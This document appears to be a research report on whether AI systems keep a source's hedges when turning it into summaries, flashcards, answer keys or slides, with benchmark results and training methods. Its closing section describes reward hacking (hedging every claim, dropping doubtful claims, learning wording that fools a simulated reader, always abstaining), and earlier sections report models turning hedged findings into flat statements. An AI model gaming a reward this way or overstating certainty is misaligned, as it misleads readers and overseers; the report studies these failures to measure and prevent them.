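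With the final field, the next agent could search for "drug X receptor binding comparison" instead of "drug X receptor R interactions", which assumes the answer.

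## Testing whether uncertainty survived

A developer who adds a confidence field to a flashcard program, or tells a slide generator to keep hedges, can't tell whether the change worked by reading the output alone. In the most detailed test so far, which uses hospital records, Du and colleagues scored each claim separately. That makes it a useful model for testing flashcards, answer keys and slides.

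### The hospital-records benchmark

The benchmark contains 1,200 documents, 200 of each of six kinds, including radiology findings, discharge diagnoses and pathology reports. A program searched them for uncertainty cues from a fixed list and paired each cue with the medical finding it qualified. In "pulmonary embolism cannot be excluded", the cue is "cannot be excluded" and the finding is pulmonary embolism. The program found 9,184 pairs and sorted them into five levels.

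| Level | Typical cue | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Certain absent | "no evidence of" | 3,233 |
| Probable | "likely" | 2,147 |
| Possible | "may represent" | 2,631 |
| Indeterminate | "unclear" | 467 |
| Not asserted, only to be checked | "rule out" | 706 |

Du and colleagues used fixed rules for this step because a language model would have been a poor choice for labelling a test of language models.

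Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b (an open model from OpenAI) then rewrote every document as a short handover summary for the next clinician and as a plain-language version for the patient. Each model did both tasks with a simple request and again with a guarded one, which told it not to turn hedged statements into definite ones.

Five measures describe what happened to the pairs:

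| Measure | What it counts | As a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Target retained rate | Findings that appear in the new text | All source pairs |
| Uncertainty retained rate | Findings still at their original level | Retained findings |
| Certainty assertion rate | Findings that lost their cue and became flat statements | Retained findings |
| Partial certainty rate | Findings that moved towards certainty but kept some doubt | Retained findings |
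| Over-hedging rate | Findings that moved away from certainty | Retained findings |

Because the last four rates leave out dropped findings, none of them shows how much of the source arrived intact. Multiplying the first two rates gives that figure:

intact share = (retained ÷ all pairs) × (at original level ÷ retained) = at original level ÷ all pairs.

In the results below, the first percentage in each cell is for the simple request and the second is for the guarded one.

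| Model and task | Retained | At original level | Flat statement | Intact share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, patient version | 33 → 37 | 34 → 43 | 45 → 40 | 11 → 16 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, summary | 55 → 68 | 43 → 63 | 42 → 25 | 24 → 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, patient version | 47 → 48 | 39 → 46 | 43 → 37 | 18 → 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, summary | 50 → 62 | 46 → 63 | 38 → 24 | 23 → 39 |
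| gpt-oss-120b, patient version | 48 → 51 | 38 → 48 | 43 → 34 | 18 → 24 |
| gpt-oss-120b, summary | 53 → 59 | 44 → 56 | 38 → 29 | 24 → 33 |

With the simple request, the models kept the right level of certainty for only 34% to 46% of the findings they retained, and turned about two in five into flat statements. They moved another 4% to 6% part of the way towards certainty, and over-hedged about 2% at most.

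The guarded request improved results for every model and task, but the best result was still about 63%. The request also included an instruction to preserve the original level of detail, which may be why the models retained more findings, so the sentence about hedges may not account for all of the improvement.

BERTScore, a standard measure of text similarity that uses a language model to compare the meaning of words in two texts, would not have revealed most of this. It stayed between 82% and 86% in all 12 conditions. Gemini's summaries from the simple request and gpt-oss-120b's from the guarded one scored almost the same (84.65% and 84.64%), but their intact shares were 23% and 33%. Deleting "possible" changes one word in a long document, so it barely affects a score averaged over the whole text.

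### How far to trust the percentages

The five levels of uncertainty include "certain absent," which covers firm claims such as a doctor's "no evidence of pneumonia" and accounts for 35% of the pairs. The published rates combine all five levels, so they don't show the results for hedged findings alone.

In gpt-oss-120b's summaries from the simple request, 44% of retained findings were at the right level. The model could therefore have preserved anywhere from about 14% of the hedges, if it got every negative finding right, to about 68%, if it got every negative wrong. Both figures assume that it retained hedged and negative findings equally often.

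Some of the apparent errors may come from the scoring. A patient version might say "the scan did not show pneumonia", which keeps the meaning, but "did not show" isn't on the list of cues. If the scoring applied that list to the new text, which the paper doesn't make clear, it could count the sentence as a definite statement that the patient has pneumonia.

The program could also miss findings that the models kept but reworded. It looked for the same words, a variant of them, or a term with the same code in a medical dictionary, and a looser everyday phrase might match none of these. By this measure, Haiku retained 55% of findings when asked for a brief summary but only 33% when asked for a patient version, a task that didn't call for shortening. Du and colleagues conclude that the patient versions left out more content, but missed paraphrases could explain part of the gap.

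The rates for retained findings should also add up to 100%, because each finding either stayed at its level or moved. They total between 84% and 93%, and the paper doesn't explain the rest. The gap is largest for Haiku's patient versions from the simple request. If every unexplained finding there had kept its level, the intact share would rise from 11% to 16%.

The labels also contain errors. Two of the researchers, both with medical backgrounds, checked 891 pairs and judged 82% correct. Some cues fit more than one level. "Possible" and "could be" are listed under both "possible" and "not asserted", while "concerning for" counts as probable in the paper's main table and possible in its full list. Confusing neighbouring levels matters less because in most of the recorded errors the cue was lost completely.

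These problems make the exact percentages doubtful. But the same scoring applied to both requests, so the problems don't explain why the guarded request did better with every model. The three models are also small or old by the standards of December 2026, so the results are more dated than the method.

### An earlier test on articles

In *Aligning Uncertainty*, Kolagar and Zarcone (2024) tried to measure how much uncertainty passes from a text to its summary. They asked GPT-4 to summarize 150 articles from an education news site and a self-help blog. GPT-4 also labelled the expressions of uncertainty in the articles and summaries using five types, including lack of knowledge ("it may be raining"), belief ("he believes that") and conditions ("if it rains").

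The summaries contained 632 such expressions, of which 426 (67%) matched one of the same type in the most similar passage of the article. Those passages contained 865 expressions, so the summaries kept 49% of them. The share falls to 30% if passages the summaries skipped are included, because the full articles contained 1,425 expressions. As in the hospital test, the result depends heavily on whether omissions are counted.

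Matching expressions of uncertainty by type doesn't show whether their strength survived. "Almost certainly" and "possibly" both express a lack of knowledge, so a summary could replace one with the other and still get full marks. Du and colleagues' levels are better suited to detecting when a summary sounds more certain than its source.

When a model is used as a scorer, its accuracy has to be measured on texts that nobody has corrected for it. In the labelling, two linguists checked 15 articles and found that only 58.8% of the elements in GPT-4's labels were right. After two rounds of revision using the linguists' corrections and reasons, GPT-4 got everything right on those 15 articles. On two others that the linguists checked later, its accuracy was 80.4%.

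### Scoring a drug X slide by hand

A reader can apply the same method by hand to a single slide. In this invented example, someone asks for a slide based on the answer about drug X and gets four bullets. Claim A is firm, and claims B to E each carry a doubt or limit.

| Claim in the answer | Slide bullet | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A. Regulators licensed it in 2019 | Licensed in 2019 | Firm claim still firm |
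| B. In two trials in adults, it cut migraine by about two days a month | About 2 fewer migraine days a month in two adult trials | Kept at its level |
| C. It probably works by blocking receptor R | Blocks receptor R | Flattened |
| D. It may raise blood pressure | Raises blood pressure | Flattened |
| E. Nobody knows whether it is safe in pregnancy | (none) | Dropped |

The slide keeps three of the four qualified claims (75%). Of those three, one still has its original level of uncertainty (33%) and two have become flat statements (67%). So one of the original four claims (25%) is on the slide with its uncertainty intact.

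If the slide generator now deletes the bullets for C and D, the share of retained claims at the right level rises from 33% to 100%, even though the audience has lost the blood-pressure warning. Retention falls to 25% and the intact share stays at 25%, so a test should report all three figures together. The intact share also gives losing the mechanism the same weight as losing the pregnancy warning. A tester can address this by marking the safety claims in advance and listing what happened to each one.

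A program that searched for Du and colleagues' cues would skip claim B, which contains none of them, and would find claim E only if the answer said "unknown" instead of "nobody knows". The claim record avoids both problems by stating the limits and doubts that the scorer should look for.

### A test for cards, keys and slides

The test should start with sources whose uncertainties are known, ideally answers written for the test with a claim record for each. These sources should include every kind of uncertainty signal, since a model might keep "probably" but drop "in adults". An invented drug is a useful subject because neither the model nor the readers can fill gaps from what they already know.

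Each source also needs firm claims as controls. Without them, an instruction to keep hedges might score well just because the model hedges everything. Du and colleagues' benchmark has no level for findings that are definitely present, so it can't show whether a model turns "pneumonia" into "possible pneumonia".

A stricter test is to write each source twice, changing only the certainty of one claim. In one version, researchers have established that drug X blocks receptor R, and in the other they disagree about whether it does. If both versions lead to a card with the answer "receptor R", students can't tell from the card whether the claim is established or disputed.

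At least three requests are worth comparing for each format: a plain one ("make flashcards from this"), one that asks for hedges and limits to be kept, and one that asks for "just the answers, no notes". The third tests whether any uncertainty remains when the user seems not to want it. None should ask for a fixed number of items unless the test also covers padding.

What counts as preserved depends on the format:

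- On a flashcard, the scorer should read the question and answer together, because "What is the leading explanation?" already contains some doubt.
- An answer key can be tested by using it. A marker grades prepared answers to the pregnancy question, and the key passes if "not known" gets credit and "safe" and "unsafe" do not.
- A slide should be scored as an exported image without its speaker notes, and then one bullet at a time, as if someone had copied that bullet elsewhere.

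The number of claims matters more than the number of artifacts. If a test finds that 40 of 100 retained claims lost their hedges, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. Distinguishing a loss rate of 40% from one of 30% takes roughly 350 retained claims per request, or about 90 sources with four doubtful claims each if the model drops none. Using the same sources for every request can reduce that number, but it rises if claims from the same source tend to keep or lose their hedges together.

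#### Repeated conversion

Some artifacts go through several conversions, so part of the test should be to turn an answer into a summary, the summary into a slide and the slide into cards, comparing each version with the original answer. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, ran a much longer chain, in which Gemini 3.0 Flash passed on the "important parts" of a 195-word news article 100 times. On average, 8.8 of the article's 26 tracked details survived. Hedges were among the first to disappear, with a half-life of one step, while the text's similarity to the original was still about 0.78 at the end. The half-life is a rough figure because the article had only two hedges, even though the researchers ran the whole chain 100 times.

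Another of their experiments shows why results for firm and doubtful claims should be reported separately. They wrote ten versions of a passage about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain. Assertiveness scores initially ranged from 2.4 to 7.2 on a scale from 0 to 10, but after 100 steps all ten were close to 4.4. Because the tentative versions had become more assertive and the assertive ones less assertive, an average over all ten would have hidden much of the change.

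#### Readers who see only the artifact

The final part of the test needs people who have not seen the original answer before. One group reads the answer and another reads only the cards, key or slide. Both groups then rate how likely each claim is to be true, from 0 to 100, or choose "I can't tell from this". Counting hedges can't replace this step because people interpret the same wording differently.

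Writing each source twice, once with claim C stated firmly and once with it disputed, makes the results easy to interpret. Suppose people who read the full answer rate the claim at 94 in the firm version and 72 in the disputed one, a difference of 22 points. If people who saw only the cards rate it at 92 and 90, the difference is 2 points, so the cards kept about 9% of the original difference.

Readers should rate the claims rather than the deck or summary that contains them. Ghafouri and Ferrara also had people read either original texts or versions that had been through 100 transmission steps. They found the transmitted versions more credible and polished, but remembered fewer facts from them. A test that asked whether a deck seemed trustworthy might therefore reward a model for removing doubts.

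### Rules, models and people as scorers

Scoring with fixed rules takes little compute and gives the same result every time, and anyone can see why a claim passed or failed. But it can miss hedges that aren't on its word list. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) counted hedges in Japanese YouTube transcripts before and after a model shortened them. Conversational hedges became less common, while formal ones held steady or became slightly more common, depending on how the researchers prepared the text. Counting only formal hedges would therefore have shown no loss.

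Fixed levels are also crude. Under Du and colleagues' main measure, changing "probably" to "possibly" is as much a failure as deleting it, though the other rates separate the two. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2026) describes a finer method, which uses an expert-checked ranking of common hedging phrases to give each finding a probability. A scorer could use such a scale to measure how much the expressed certainty changed. The ranking comes from radiology, so a deck on another subject might need its own.

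A language model can recognize paraphrases that a word list misses, but it also makes mistakes. Du and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 500 snippets and asked it to assign each finding to one of the five levels. Its answers matched the benchmark's labels 78% of the time. It did best on "certain absent" and worst on "possible", which it had to distinguish from the levels on either side.

When Gemini saw several snippets at once, its scores for "probable" and "possible" rose by about ten points, while those for "indeterminate" and "not asserted" fell slightly. This gives some support for showing a model scorer the source and the artifact together, as Belem and colleagues' pairwise judge does. Ranking snippets by certainty was harder than labelling them. Gemini ordered pairs correctly 86% of the time, but sets of five only 48% of the time. A model scorer should therefore compare one pair of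 claims at a time.

Whole decks are also difficult to score, because the scorer first has to find which card or bullet matches each claim. Belem and colleagues checked their document-level judge for radiology on 160 rewrites in which they had raised, lowered or kept the certainty. Its verdicts generally followed the intended direction, but the researchers don't regard this as a full validation.

Human judgment is the standard that the other methods try to match, but people are slow and often disagree. They agree more on narrow questions. The two reviewers of the hospital labels, who only had to judge whether the program had picked out the right finding and cue, had a Cohen's kappa of 0.61 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Belem and colleagues' annotators, who had to judge which of two texts sounded more certain, agreed much less. It is therefore better to ask a human scorer whether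 a card still mentions that researchers disagree than to ask how certain the card sounds.

A sensible test uses rules to catch missing numbers and exact phrases, a model to compare each remaining claim with its source, and two people to check a random sample of the model's verdicts. The sample should include claims the model passed as well as those it failed, otherwise the check won't find errors the model missed.

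Planted errors can test the scorer. An unchanged copy of the source should get full marks, and a copy with every hedge deleted should fail on every hedged claim. In *SlideLab*, Vats, Sharma and Wang (2026) used planted errors to compare four ways of evaluating slides. They damaged 15 good slide decks by inserting a false number, shrinking the figures, removing slides or shuffling their order. Two of the four evaluations failed to detect the false number. Only ConfArena, the researchers' own method, detected all four kinds of damage. None of the damage involved removing a hedge, so the experiment doesn't show whether any of the four would detect a change from "may raise blood pressure" to "raises blood pressure".

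### Benchmarks that come close

There seems to be no published benchmark that tests whether flashcards, answer keys or slides preserve their source's uncertainty, but parts of several existing benchmarks could be used to build one.

The closest existing test is for slides. *X+Slides* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses 8,133 questions about source documents on 113 topics and checks which ones a model can answer from the visible slides, ignoring speaker notes. It scores questions about limitations separately, which makes it a useful measure of dropped caveats. The slides covered between 25% and 73% of the limitations that mattered to the intended audience, weighted by importance, depending on the slide generator, the request and the audience. The benchmark also checks whether the source supports each claim on the slides, but it doesn't score how certain the claim sounds. A lenient checker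 could therefore accept "blocks receptor R" when the source says "probably blocks receptor R".

Two other evaluations use simulated readers who see only the artifact, but neither removes the need for human readers. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of such tests, describes PaperQuiz, which asks AI models 100 questions about a research paper after showing them only a poster made from it. Its human comparison involved one PhD-level participant and five papers. ConfArena simulates a conference audience that sees only the slides. It picked the same best deck as most human judges for 78% of papers, but this doesn't show that it can estimate how sure a person will feel about a claim.

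For answer keys, *BenchMarker* (2026) provides a toolkit that flags flawed multiple-choice questions, but warns against relying on it without human checks. For flashcards, Kirkby and Matuschak's labelled cards cover faults such as a question with several valid answers, but not the loss of hedges that were in the source.

*PresentBench* (2026) may be the easiest to adapt, because it scores each slide deck against a checklist written for that deck. A tester could turn every line of a claim record into a checklist item, such as "limits the effect to adults" or "presents the mechanism as disputed". PresentBench was one of the two evaluations that missed the false number in Vats and colleagues' experiment, so the new items would also need to be tested with planted errors.

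## Training models to preserve uncertainty

Telling a model to keep hedges reduces certainty inflation but leaves much of it in place. This may be partly because ordinary training teaches models to avoid hedges, so several research groups have tried changing what training rewards.

### How ratings and tests discourage hedges

To train a chat model on human preferences, developers usually ask people which of two answers they prefer. A *reward model* learns to predict these choices, and the chat model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. *Relying on the Unreliable* tested an open reward model in 2023 by giving it the opening words of answers to questions about capital cities. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, openings with strengtheners scored 0.82, and hedged openings scored −1.86. This reward model therefore scored the plain wording typical of flashcards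 almost six points higher than hedged wording.

The bias was much weaker in the human choices. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that people rejected and 4.47% of the ones they chose. People may also have rejected some hedged answers because the answers were wrong. One of the four sets of ratings covered summaries, which makes it more plausible that the bias affects conversions. However, the reported averages don't separate summaries from the other texts.

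Tests of AI models also discourage doubt. Under right-or-wrong grading, "I don't know" scores zero, while a guess with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 on average. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*, and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 75%, the deduction is three points. Answering "receptor R" at 70% confidence would then score 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 on average, so the model would do better to abstain.

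A later paper by the same group, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), reports a test in which four leading models answered each of 4,326 factual questions twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. This check cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% to 14%, but it also cut right answers from 49% to 42%, so a leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank the more careful version lower. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the check improved every model's score at every error penalty tested.

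Stating the rule may do less for small models. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Adding a line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% then changed that rate by less than one percentage point, whereas the four leading models abstained more as the threshold rose.

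Recent models still give readers little warning when they are wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%, so a hedge was some indication of error, but not a reliable one.

Nearly all of this evidence is about how models answer questions. The same training could plausibly make models drop hedges when they convert a text, but these studies did not test that.

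### Rewarding calibrated readers

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) proposed judging a text by what its readers come to believe. They define a model as well calibrated if people who read its text can then make well-calibrated forecasts, regardless of the model's wording.

The researchers trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model, in two stages. They first turned trivia questions into requests for a paragraph on the topic and sampled many paragraphs for each request. A stronger model merged these into one paragraph whose confidence statements reflected how often each claim appeared. If 90% of the samples named one band and 5% named another, the merged paragraph would give both names, with much more confidence in the first. They then trained Llama to write paragraphs like these directly.

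The second stage used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model produces many outputs and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A simulated reader received a new paragraph and the original trivia question, listed the possible answers and gave each a probability. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader gave the correct answer. A probability of 70% produced a reward of −0.36 and a probability of 2% produced −3.9, so confident mistakes were heavily penalized.

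Both simulated and human readers made much better-calibrated forecasts with the trained model than with a version of Llama trained for factual accuracy, and the trained model was at least as accurate. The improvement carried over to biographies, which were not part of the training. Band and colleagues told readers to ignore what they already knew, so the results don't show how a specialist would respond.

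This method trains a model to write the first answer, not to convert it into another format. Merging the sampled paragraphs was a kind of conversion, but the stronger model did it from a prompt, and no reward depended on the quality of the merged text.

### Rewarding accurate confidence figures

Other researchers ask the model for a number and score that. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer and a confidence figure, using this reward:

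reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Earlier methods scored only the stated confidence, so a model could get a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence. The added correctness term removes that incentive. A model that is 70% likely to be right, and states 70%, scores 0.7 − 0.21 = 0.49 on average, while the deliberately wrong answer scores 0. In general, a model that states its true chance *p* of being right scores *p*² on average, so it does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

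The main experiment used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples, so that the data would include questions the model couldn't answer reliably. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on these questions and on six other datasets. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, after grouping answers by confidence.

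| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, then prompted to analyse its doubts | 62.3% | 0.34 | 52.6% | 0.39 |
| Reward that includes confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

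With the right-or-wrong reward, the model was right 63% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37. These add up to 1, so it probably stated nearly 100% confidence almost every time. Its calibration error on HotpotQA was still lower than the base model's because it was right more often. On the other datasets, where its accuracy barely changed, calibration got worse. The evidence that right-or-wrong rewards harm calibration is therefore strongest for unfamiliar questions.

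Rewarding confidence worked far better than prompting the model to analyse its doubts. But on unfamiliar datasets, the model's stated confidence was still off by about 21 percentage points on average.

This method also trains the first answer. It puts the confidence figure in a separate field after the answer, so a converter that copies only the answer onto a flashcard leaves out the confidence figure.

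### Metacognitive feedback

In AI research, *metacognition* means a model's ability to judge its own performance. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) uses these judgments in a method called RLMF. Its main aim is faithful expression, so it compares a model's stated confidence mainly with its internal confidence rather than with the facts.

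The model writes several answers to a question and gives every sentence a confidence score. The researchers estimate its internal confidence in each sentence from repeated samples and count how many scores come close enough. They also ask the model to predict that share. The match between the prediction and the actual share is

Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)².

If an answer's scores are more faithful than average, RLMF multiplies the part of the training signal that rewards faithfulness by 1 + Z. Suppose 80% of the scores in such an answer are close enough. The multiplier is 1.99 if the model predicted 90% and 1.64 if it predicted 20%. Both answers are reinforced, but the one with the better self-assessment is reinforced more. Separate rewards for correct answers and factual calibration discourage the model from sacrificing either.

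Training used 2,000 factual questions from the PopQA dataset. Half were those on which the model had rated its own faithfulness highest, and half were those on which it had rated it lowest. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, then turned the numerical scores into hedges. The table shows average faithfulness on ten datasets, where 1 is perfect. The supervised method comes from *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025), which fine-tuned models on answers with suitable hedges.

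| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Supervised examples | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Reinforcement learning without the self-assessment | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| RLMF, numerical scores | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| RLMF, after rewriting into hedges | 0.82 | 0.83 |

The paper's headline figure, an improvement of up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning, is for Qwen, which did slightly worse with standard training than with no training. For Llama, the improvement was 9%. Both small models expressed their confidence more faithfully than GPT-5 (0.61) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.70), though they answered far fewer questions correctly.

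Reinforcement learning again trains the model only on the first answer, and a prompted model does the rewriting. The last two rows are still encouraging for conversion. When every sentence had a score beside it, the prompted model could put the confidence into words with almost no loss of faithfulness, which supports making a claim record first. However, the rewriter kept the whole answer and did not have to shorten it to fit on a card.

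### Extending the reader-based reward to cards and slides

Nobody seems to have published a method for training models to preserve uncertainty in flashcards, answer keys or slides. Kirkby and Matuschak trained models to judge flashcards, with little success, and their labels did not cover whether a card had dropped a hedge.

Band and colleagues' approach could fill this gap if it were changed to hide the original answer from the reader. A model would convert an answer into a card or slide, and a simulated reader would see only that card or slide and estimate the probability that each claim is true. The converter's loss would be the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false.

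Claim C, that drug X works by blocking receptor R, has a 70% chance of being true. If a flat card leaves the reader 98% sure, the expected loss is

0.7 × (1 − 0.98)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.98)² ≈ 0.288.

If a marked card leaves the reader 70% sure, it is

0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21.

If a claim has probability *p* and a reader gives it probability *q*, the expected loss is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term comes from the uncertainty of the claim itself, and the converter can change only the second. When *p* is 0.3 or 0.7, no wording can reduce the expected loss below 0.21.

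The next table applies this to claims A to D, assuming that readers are 98% sure of a claim stated flatly and 70% sure of one stated with "probably". The first assumption is plausible, since *Relying on the Unreliable* found that people relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers with strengtheners.

| Claim | Chance of being true | Flat card | "Probably" on every card | Each card marked correctly |
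|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Licensed in 2019 | 99% | 0.010 | 0.094 | 0.010 |
| B. Cuts migraine by two days | 95% | 0.048 | 0.110 | 0.048 |
| C. Blocks receptor R | 70% | 0.288 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| D. Raises blood pressure | 40% | 0.576 | 0.330 | 0.240 |
| Total | | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.507 |

Correct marking has the lowest total, and most of its advantage over flat cards comes from claim D.

These are averages, so the worse card can still have the lower loss on a single claim. If receptor R turns out to be correct, as it would seven times in ten, the flat card's loss is almost zero and the marked card's is 0.09. It would take about 40 independent claims like this one to tell with reasonable confidence which kind of card has the lower average loss.

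If the goal is only to preserve what the source expressed, the reader's probability can instead be compared with the source's. The flat card then has a loss of (0.98 − 0.7)² ≈ 0.078 every time, and the marked card has a loss of zero. This also works for unsettled claims, but the converter will pass on any errors in the source's confidence.

Some claims need different questions. For claim B, the reader should also say whether the trials covered children, because otherwise a card could drop "in adults" without penalty. For claim E, the right response is "nobody knows", and a probability of 50% should earn less credit.

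### Examples, preference pairs and a checker

A simpler option is to fine-tune a model on examples of faithful conversions, such as the rewritten cards for drug X. This teaches the format quickly and doesn't need a simulated reader. But the model may learn only a few stock phrases. Liu and colleagues found that Eikema and colleagues' method produced repetitive hedges and worked best on questions similar to those used in training. Supervised training can also damage other abilities. When Damani and colleagues added a short stage of it before reinforcement learning on mathematics, accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%, although calibration improved.

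Preference pairs address the bias against hedges more directly. Each pair would contain two cards that differ only in certainty, such as "probably blocks receptor R" and "blocks receptor R". If the source uses "probably", the first card is preferred. An equal number of pairs should have sources that state the claim firmly, so that the second card is preferred. Otherwise, the model could learn to hedge every claim. The pairs show which card is better but not by how much, so they can't easily teach the difference between 70% and 80% certainty.

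A checker that rejects inflated drafts works even with converters that users can't retrain. With Belem and colleagues' fullest instructions, 19.4% of paraphrases still sounded surer than their source. At the rates from an early trial of their judge, a checker would catch 91% of these and wrongly reject 13% of the others. About 2.4% of accepted drafts would then be inflated, and the converter would have to redo 28% of its drafts. The trial used deliberate changes, so a checker would probably miss more when the changes are subtle.

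A developer could combine these approaches by starting with the checker, using the drafts that pass as supervised examples, and turning to reinforcement learning only if too many errors remain.

### How a model could game the reward

Reinforcement learning favors whatever outputs score highest, including ones the designer didn't want. The easiest way for a model to raise its score is to hedge everything. In the table of expected losses, putting "probably" on every card gives a lower loss than leaving it off every card, so training could reach this stage and improve slowly from there. Firm claims such as the licensing date need to make up a large share of the training set, because needless hedging adds the most loss on those claims.

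A cruder remedy is to penalize hedges by number. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, allows one to three hedges in a typical caption and multiplies the reward by about 0.905 for each extra one. This may suit image captions, since most of what they describe is visible, but it would penalize accurate expressions of doubt in a deck about a poorly understood drug. The number of hedges allowed should therefore depend on the source.

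Rewarding a model for leaving answers blank carries a similar risk. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" can reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. But Moon cites other research in which a model trained with an option to abstain ended up always abstaining. The reward for a blank therefore has to stay below the reward for a well-supported answer.

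A converter could also drop doubtful claims, and squared error does little to prevent this. If claim D, the blood-pressure warning, is missing, a reader with no other information might give it 50%, for an expected loss of 0.25. Including it with the correct marking gives 0.24, an improvement of only 0.01. The designer should add a separate penalty for each claim in the claim record that is missing from the output, with the largest penalties for safety warnings. Checking the output against the record also guards against vague claims. Band and colleagues suggest that their model's high accuracy on biographies came partly from making less precise statements, which are easier to get right.

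If training penalizes omissions, the best-scoring flashcard might be a copy of the whole answer, which is far too long to review. A word limit prevents this, but it has to leave room for a short statement of uncertainty, such as "Disputed; about 70% likely". People should also try a sample of the cards, since models are bad at predicting whether a card will work in review.

Finally, the converter may learn wording that works only on the simulated reader. For example, adding "(70%)" might always produce the right response from the simulated reader, even on cards where a person would mistake the number for a trial result. Band and colleagues limited this problem by penalizing the model for moving too far from its starting behaviour, and they tested the finished model on people. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) uses several models to judge how confident a sentence sounds,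 which reduces the effect of any one model's quirks. The models can still share a bias, so the final test should include human readers who played no part in training.

That test should also vary the request. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model to abstain according to a stated threshold, but adding one line to the prompt made it stop abstaining.
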